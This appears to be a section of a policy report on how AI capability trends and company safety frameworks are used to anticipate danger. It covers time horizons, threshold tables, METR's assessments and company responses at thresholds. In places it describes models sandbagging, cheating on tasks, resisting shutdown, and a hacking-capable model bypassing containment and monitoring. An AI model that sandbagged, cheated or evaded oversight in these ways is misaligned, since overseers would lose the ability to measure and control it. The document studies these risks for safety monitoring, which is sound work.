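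| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Slope (β) | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would grow 3.8-fold in those seven months. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew somewhat less, doubling about every five months, and its 80% horizon hardly grew. So Naam's finding of slow growth at 80% success can be correct while growth at 50% is fairly close to METR's trend. The two growth rates differ because the curve of success rate against task length became flatter. Agents improved a lot on long tasks, but the flatter curve implies that they still fail many short ones.

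The 80% result is fragile because it comes from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 31% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 32 minutes instead of 16, and it would have grown 2.5-fold since March. The same change would have raised the 50% horizon only from 2.2 to 2.4 hours. Naam's estimate of about 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes in the table, but both are based on OpenAI's data, so the agreement doesn't confirm that the growth was slow.

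If the 33-fold gap stays constant, a monitor could keep using the general measure and expect the same ability to appear in company research about 18 months later, because a 33-fold gap is about five doublings at METR's current rate. If internal horizons instead double every five months, as the 50% figures suggest, the gap roughly doubles each year. The monitor would then need to update the correction annually, but the general measure would still be useful.

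If the 80% figures are right and the trend continues, the gap will grow more than sixfold each year. A correction made in October 2026 would be badly wrong by autumn 2027. The general measure would be of little use for predicting when agents could do such work reliably, so monitors would have to measure the work directly.

The success rate that matters depends on the danger. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful to an attacker who can try a break-in repeatedly, or to a company that can run ten agents and keep the best result. An agent that runs a long research programme without supervision needs to be much more reliable, because an early mistake can spoil all the later work. Naam's figures are therefore a better argument against forecasts of fully automated AI research than against using the time horizon to warn of attacks that are easy to repeat.

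The evidence favours keeping the general measure with a correction, at least for coding-related research at a 50% success rate. That conclusion depends on the mix of delegated tasks, which could have made growth at OpenAI look faster or slower than it was. It also doesn't extend to judging philosophical arguments or designing evaluations, for which no comparable growth rates exist.

OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty by keeping a random sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March and giving the same tasks to each new model. Researchers who know the code could time themselves doing some of the tasks, mark the impossible ones, and grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Changes in what researchers delegate would then no longer affect the trend, and including short tasks would let OpenAI measure the 80% horizon directly.

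## How safety frameworks and regulators divide the task

Companies and regulators had to choose what to measure before all of this evidence exists. Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework, a document that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside review, describes these frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

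The table compares three company frameworks with two documents from public bodies. The company frameworks are version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), and version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (July 2025) is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes what models can do and sets no thresholds.

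| Document | Subject areas | Cross-cutting capabilities | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, specified risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Loss of control | Companies must assess all four risks |
| EU Code, model capabilities | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research | Autonomy, long-term planning, tool use, learning new tasks, reasoning about itself, evading oversight and others | Companies consider them as possible sources of risk |
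| OpenAI, tracked categories | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | None | Regular testing, with safeguards at set thresholds |
| OpenAI, research categories | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Long-range autonomy, sandbagging, self-replication, undermining safeguards | Research and possible further steps |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels); automated research | Capacity for sabotage in high-stakes settings | Safeguards and published risk reports |
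| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research | Reasoning that could let a model undermine human control | Safeguards at set thresholds |
| AISI | Chemistry and biology; cybersecurity; persuasion | Autonomy, self-replication, sandbagging | None |

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test. AI research is hard to place in either column. It is a field of work, but companies track it mainly because faster AI research could speed up progress in every other field.

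The EU Code has the fullest list of cross-cutting capabilities, though it doesn't argue for each entry separately. The entry on self-reasoning includes a model's ability to know that someone is evaluating it, which is part of situational awareness. The list only helps companies identify risks a model might pose, whereas they must assess the four specified risks, three of which belong to particular subject areas.

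Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to making situational awareness a trigger. A model reaches the framework's first level for dangerous reasoning when it knows enough about its setting, and is stealthy enough, that the company can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The company describes this part as exploratory.

### The reasons companies give

OpenAI explains its choices in the most detail. To become a tracked category, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

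- There is a plausible way for advanced AI to cause the harm.
- Tests can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for harm.
- The harm is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm wasn't possible, at that scale or cost or for that attacker, with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or people have no feasible way to remedy it.

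OpenAI's previous framework had a single category for model autonomy. Version 2 split it up and moved only self-improvement into the tracked categories, because OpenAI said it didn't yet understand well enough how long-range autonomy and self-replication would lead to harm. It moved nuclear weapons to the research categories because nobody can fully study their development without classified information, and physical barriers such as access to fissile material remain. It dropped persuasion because the risks didn't meet its criteria, and said that many of them need society-wide solutions.

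The second criterion can keep a capability off the tracked list because it is hard to test, however dangerous it might be. Anthropic makes a similar compromise. Its threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company tests only AI research, because it expects AI to be strongest there and finds that field easier to assess than the others. METR started with software for partly similar reasons. A monitor who follows these frameworks will therefore learn most about the fields in which AI is easiest to test.

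Another reason Anthropic monitors models' ability to do AI research is that automating this research could speed up progress so much that all the other threats arrive quickly. This ability is therefore a useful early warning, but it doesn't show whether a model can design a weapon or improve a robot today.

Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cybersecurity, and the surrounding text doesn't explain why. OpenAI's table has one, and OpenAI links cybersecurity to the cross-cutting ability to act autonomously for long periods. A model that could both hack and act this way might bypass the systems OpenAI uses to contain and watch it, which would weaken protection against every other risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, says that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, meaning an AI acting on goals its developers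 didn't intend. That is true of OpenAI's table of tracked categories, but its table of research categories also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response when a model reaches a threshold in any tracked category.

### METR's two-stage template

Testing every model for every danger would be expensive, particularly for a company whose models are well behind the best. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an undated template for such companies, puts cheap tests first. A company can stay at the first stage while three conditions hold:

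1. Its models score below set marks on general benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), MATH and a programming test.
2. They score below separate marks on inexpensive tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
3. The company hasn't trained them specially on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the company begins the second stage and tests directly for the dangerous capabilities. For example, it might ask people with technical training but no weapons expertise to perform safe laboratory tasks, some with the model's help and some without. It repeats the second-stage tests whenever it trains a model with at least four times as much effective computing power as the last one tested, and at least every six months.

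METR left the thresholds blank but supplied reference scores. On ProtocolQA, a biology test, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and the older GPT-4o 57.4%. Suppose a company sets its thresholds at 80% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 45% on ProtocolQA. A model that scores 70% on MMLU and 35% on ProtocolQA stays at the first stage if it also passes the other checks. A model that scores 70% and 50% goes on to the second stage, even though its MMLU score is the same.

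Using two stages can save a lot of work. If the first stage takes one unit of work per model, the second takes 100, and one model in ten needs both, the average is 11 units, compared with 100 if every model went straight to the second stage. Under the template, companies also forecast how much computing power it would take to reach the marks, so they can prepare for the second stage before they need it.

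The system could fail if a model becomes more capable in one subject area than in the rest. A general score wouldn't show this, so the company would depend on the cheap test for that area, which may measure the wrong skill. METR's example for cybersecurity is eyeballvul, which scores models on finding flaws in source code. A model could be poor at finding such flaws and still be good at breaking into a network by trial and error. METR lists Cybench, which gives models practical hacking tasks, as an alternative, but a company following the template could choose only one of them.

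The condition on training data provides some protection in biology and chemistry, but the template has no similar condition for a model trained heavily on hacking. It also sets no schedule for retesting a released model that is still at the first stage. If someone later built a much better scaffold for the model, as researchers did for GPT-4 Turbo in the Naptime project, the company might not notice the gain. METR recommends setting the marks well below the scores of human experts and leading models. This would catch a field that is slightly ahead, but not a dangerous skill that the test misses altogether.

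The template's examples compare new models with the best models of early 2024. This works as long as people are confident that those older models weren't dangerous. If a company raised its marks each year to match the latest models, falling below those marks would no longer be reassuring, because some of the latest models have dangerous capabilities.

### From general benchmarks to bottlenecks

The largest AI companies also start with cheap general tests and then move to expensive specific ones. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from about April 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this practice and divides the assessments into three types.

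A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the company has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on relevant benchmarks, the company can infer that it poses no more risk. The assessment usually takes days. The Forum prefers benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader abilities because companies can then draw some conclusions about a dangerous field without testing it exhaustively. It also says general benchmarks may reveal jumps in ability that specialised ones miss. However, two models can have similar general scores even though one is better in a narrow, dangerous field, so the Forum suggests asking experts in the field to look for such cases.

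A bottleneck assessment starts with a particular threat. Experts identify the step that now stops most attackers, and the company tests whether the model would remove that obstacle. If the obstacle is laboratory skill, for instance, the company tests how well the model guides a beginner through a laboratory procedure and compares the result with what an expert can do. A result well below expert level suggests the obstacle remains. These assessments take a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying.

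The conclusion depends on experts choosing the right bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of thinking up new biological threats. A model that fails a test of this ability could still help an attacker in some other way. A new tool could also let the same model pass a test it had failed, and an attacker could combine two models with different strengths. Showing that a model can't help with one essential step of an attack is reassuring only if the attacker has no other way to complete that step.

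The third type, a threat simulation, tests a large part of the attack from beginning to end, so evaluators don't have to guess which step matters. This can be worthwhile, because AI helped much less in the laboratory trial than tests of written protocols had suggested. But simulations are very expensive, and they still leave out some real obstacles, such as finding a laboratory. The Forum suggests that companies may do better to run them occasionally, as a check on risk from AI in general, than to repeat them for every model.

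Companies can decide when to start the slower tests by using leading indicators, which are quick measurements taken while a model is still in training, such as benchmark scores or how well it predicts the next word of scientific text. Better prediction suggests a better grasp of the subject, and a company can measure it before the model is ready to answer benchmark questions. Some companies have also tried giving partial credit on difficult tasks, which can show progress before a model completes any of them. An unusual rise calls for early investigation. So does an unexpectedly low score, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

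The Frontier Model Forum concedes that companies can't yet reliably predict what a rise in a benchmark score means for real-world ability, especially near a threshold. It also gives no detailed guidance on how dangerous a capability must be before more safeguards are needed. Leading indicators can therefore help a company decide when to test, but it still needs evidence from the relevant subject area to decide on safeguards.

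### METR's check on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and used the trend in general capabilities to judge directly whether OpenAI's models might become dangerous in the following six months. It considered two threats: AI that made AI researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise caused an explosion in capabilities, and AI that could acquire the resources it needed, keep them, and resist being shut down.

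METR first checked whether the model fitted the existing trend. Its 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The model's result fell between the values predicted by the seven-month and four-month doubling times. METR also looked for reasons the result might be too low. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to about three and a half hours. Also counting cheating runs as successes raised it to about five and a quarter hours, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. METR didn't think these changes would affect its conclusion.

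METR then estimated how far the trend might go by April 2026. It recalculated the growth rate and starting horizon many times from resampled data and projected each pair forward. It started each projection 60 days early because OpenAI might have been using an equally good model internally before the release. As its worst case, METR took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which was 13 hours 25 minutes. Reaching that from the central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes would take 2.3 doublings in about five months, or one every 2.2 months.

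The last step was to compare the projected ability with what each threat would require. METR believed that, under most reasonable projections, future models would probably still fail more than half the time at software tasks that take an expert over 20 hours. Agents had also done worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. Some could finish hour-long programming tasks but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

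For AI research, METR also considered the time people spend checking agents' work. If an agent writes code instantly but a person needs 15% of the original working time to review and correct it, the work goes at most 6.7 times as fast (1 / 0.15). A tenfold speed-up requires people to spend no more than 10% of the original time, and METR thought reviewing code in detail would often take longer. It expected that a speed-up this large would require near-complete automation, which seemed unlikely for agents with an 80% horizon of only a few hours. It therefore judged the risk from both threats to be low, provided that the trend continued.

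That condition mattered because METR hadn't estimated how likely a break was, and it relied on OpenAI's unverified statements about how OpenAI had trained and used the model. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Later models came close to METR's worst case and then probably passed it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two months before the end of the projection, and Claude Mythos Preview prompted METR's 16-hour warning that spring. Both are Anthropic models, while METR's projection was for OpenAI's models. METR also changed its task suite in January, which makes the comparison less exact. Even so, anyone using the projection as a guide to the whole industry would have underestimated how capable models would become.

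An earlier calculation by METR suggested that the old suite might not be able to test the projection. A hypothetical agent that matched the best-performing model on each task had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. The suite could therefore hardly have distinguished a model at the projected limit from one well beyond it.

Progress has overtaken METR's projection, but METR may still have been right about the danger, because its argument also depended on agents being less reliable in real work. That argument can't hold indefinitely, though. By November 2026, METR estimated from new tasks that the best models' horizon was about a work week, roughly twice the 20-hour level it had used a year earlier. To reach the same conclusion now, METR would need to show more directly that agents can't carry out the threats.

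METR's assessment also left out misuse, including weapons and persuasion. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 far exceeded AISI's cybersecurity trend within the six months the assessment covered. METR had made no claim about that risk, so its conclusion could still be correct. A monitor using a general trend has to state which threats the comparison covers and assess the others separately.

### What companies did when models reached a threshold

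In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, then in development, might reach Critical, the highest cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's framework. The framework said OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) instead describes a partial slowdown while the final decision about the model was still pending. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller runs continued. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

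OpenAI responded this way partly because of the evidence about Astra and partly because of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Much of the later response was general. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research computers and expanded its monitoring of models during training. It required the new monitoring for tests and reinforcement learning with tools by any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, regardless of the model's cybersecurity level. For Astra, it extended the requirement to every use with tools. It estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity. OpenAI therefore used general ability to decide which models to monitor, and a specific test to decide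 which one needed the strictest controls. It also concluded that it needed a broader approach than its current framework, which it would revise.

Anthropic faced a harder measurement problem with AI research. Under its policy, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also reaches it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The earlier rate must be calculated from at least three generations of models. This second test measures progress across AI's abilities as a whole, although the danger is in one field.

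Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power together produce a 9-fold gain each year. Twice that rate would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Similarly, time horizons that grow 8-fold a year would instead grow 64-fold, doubling every two months rather than every four.

Such a change is hard to confirm. METR had access to Anthropic's internal evidence, but the interval around its estimate of the speed-up still included values both below and above a doubling. Waiting for several generations of models would make a test more reliable, but the warning could then come too late.

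Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by letting the company act on a forecast. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected, not what it had seen in current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerned a single model and the other the company's overall rate of progress.

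In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewer METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but already found it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold. If so, a warning based on general progress was about four months late. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists updated thresholds for both AI research and new chemical and biological weapons, so a monitor who compares a company's statements over time has to check whether the thresholds have changed.

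Crossing a threshold no longer has the same consequence as under Anthropic's first policy, which, as GovAI recounts, committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic (2026), which replaced that policy in February 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still has some firm duties once it reaches the AI research threshold, including getting an outside review whenever it removes important information from its public risk report.

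Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also suggests tracking the research process itself. The company would publish the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures could help outsiders judge why progress has sped up. If AI's share of the research rose while computing power stayed the same, automation would be a more likely explanation than if both had grown.
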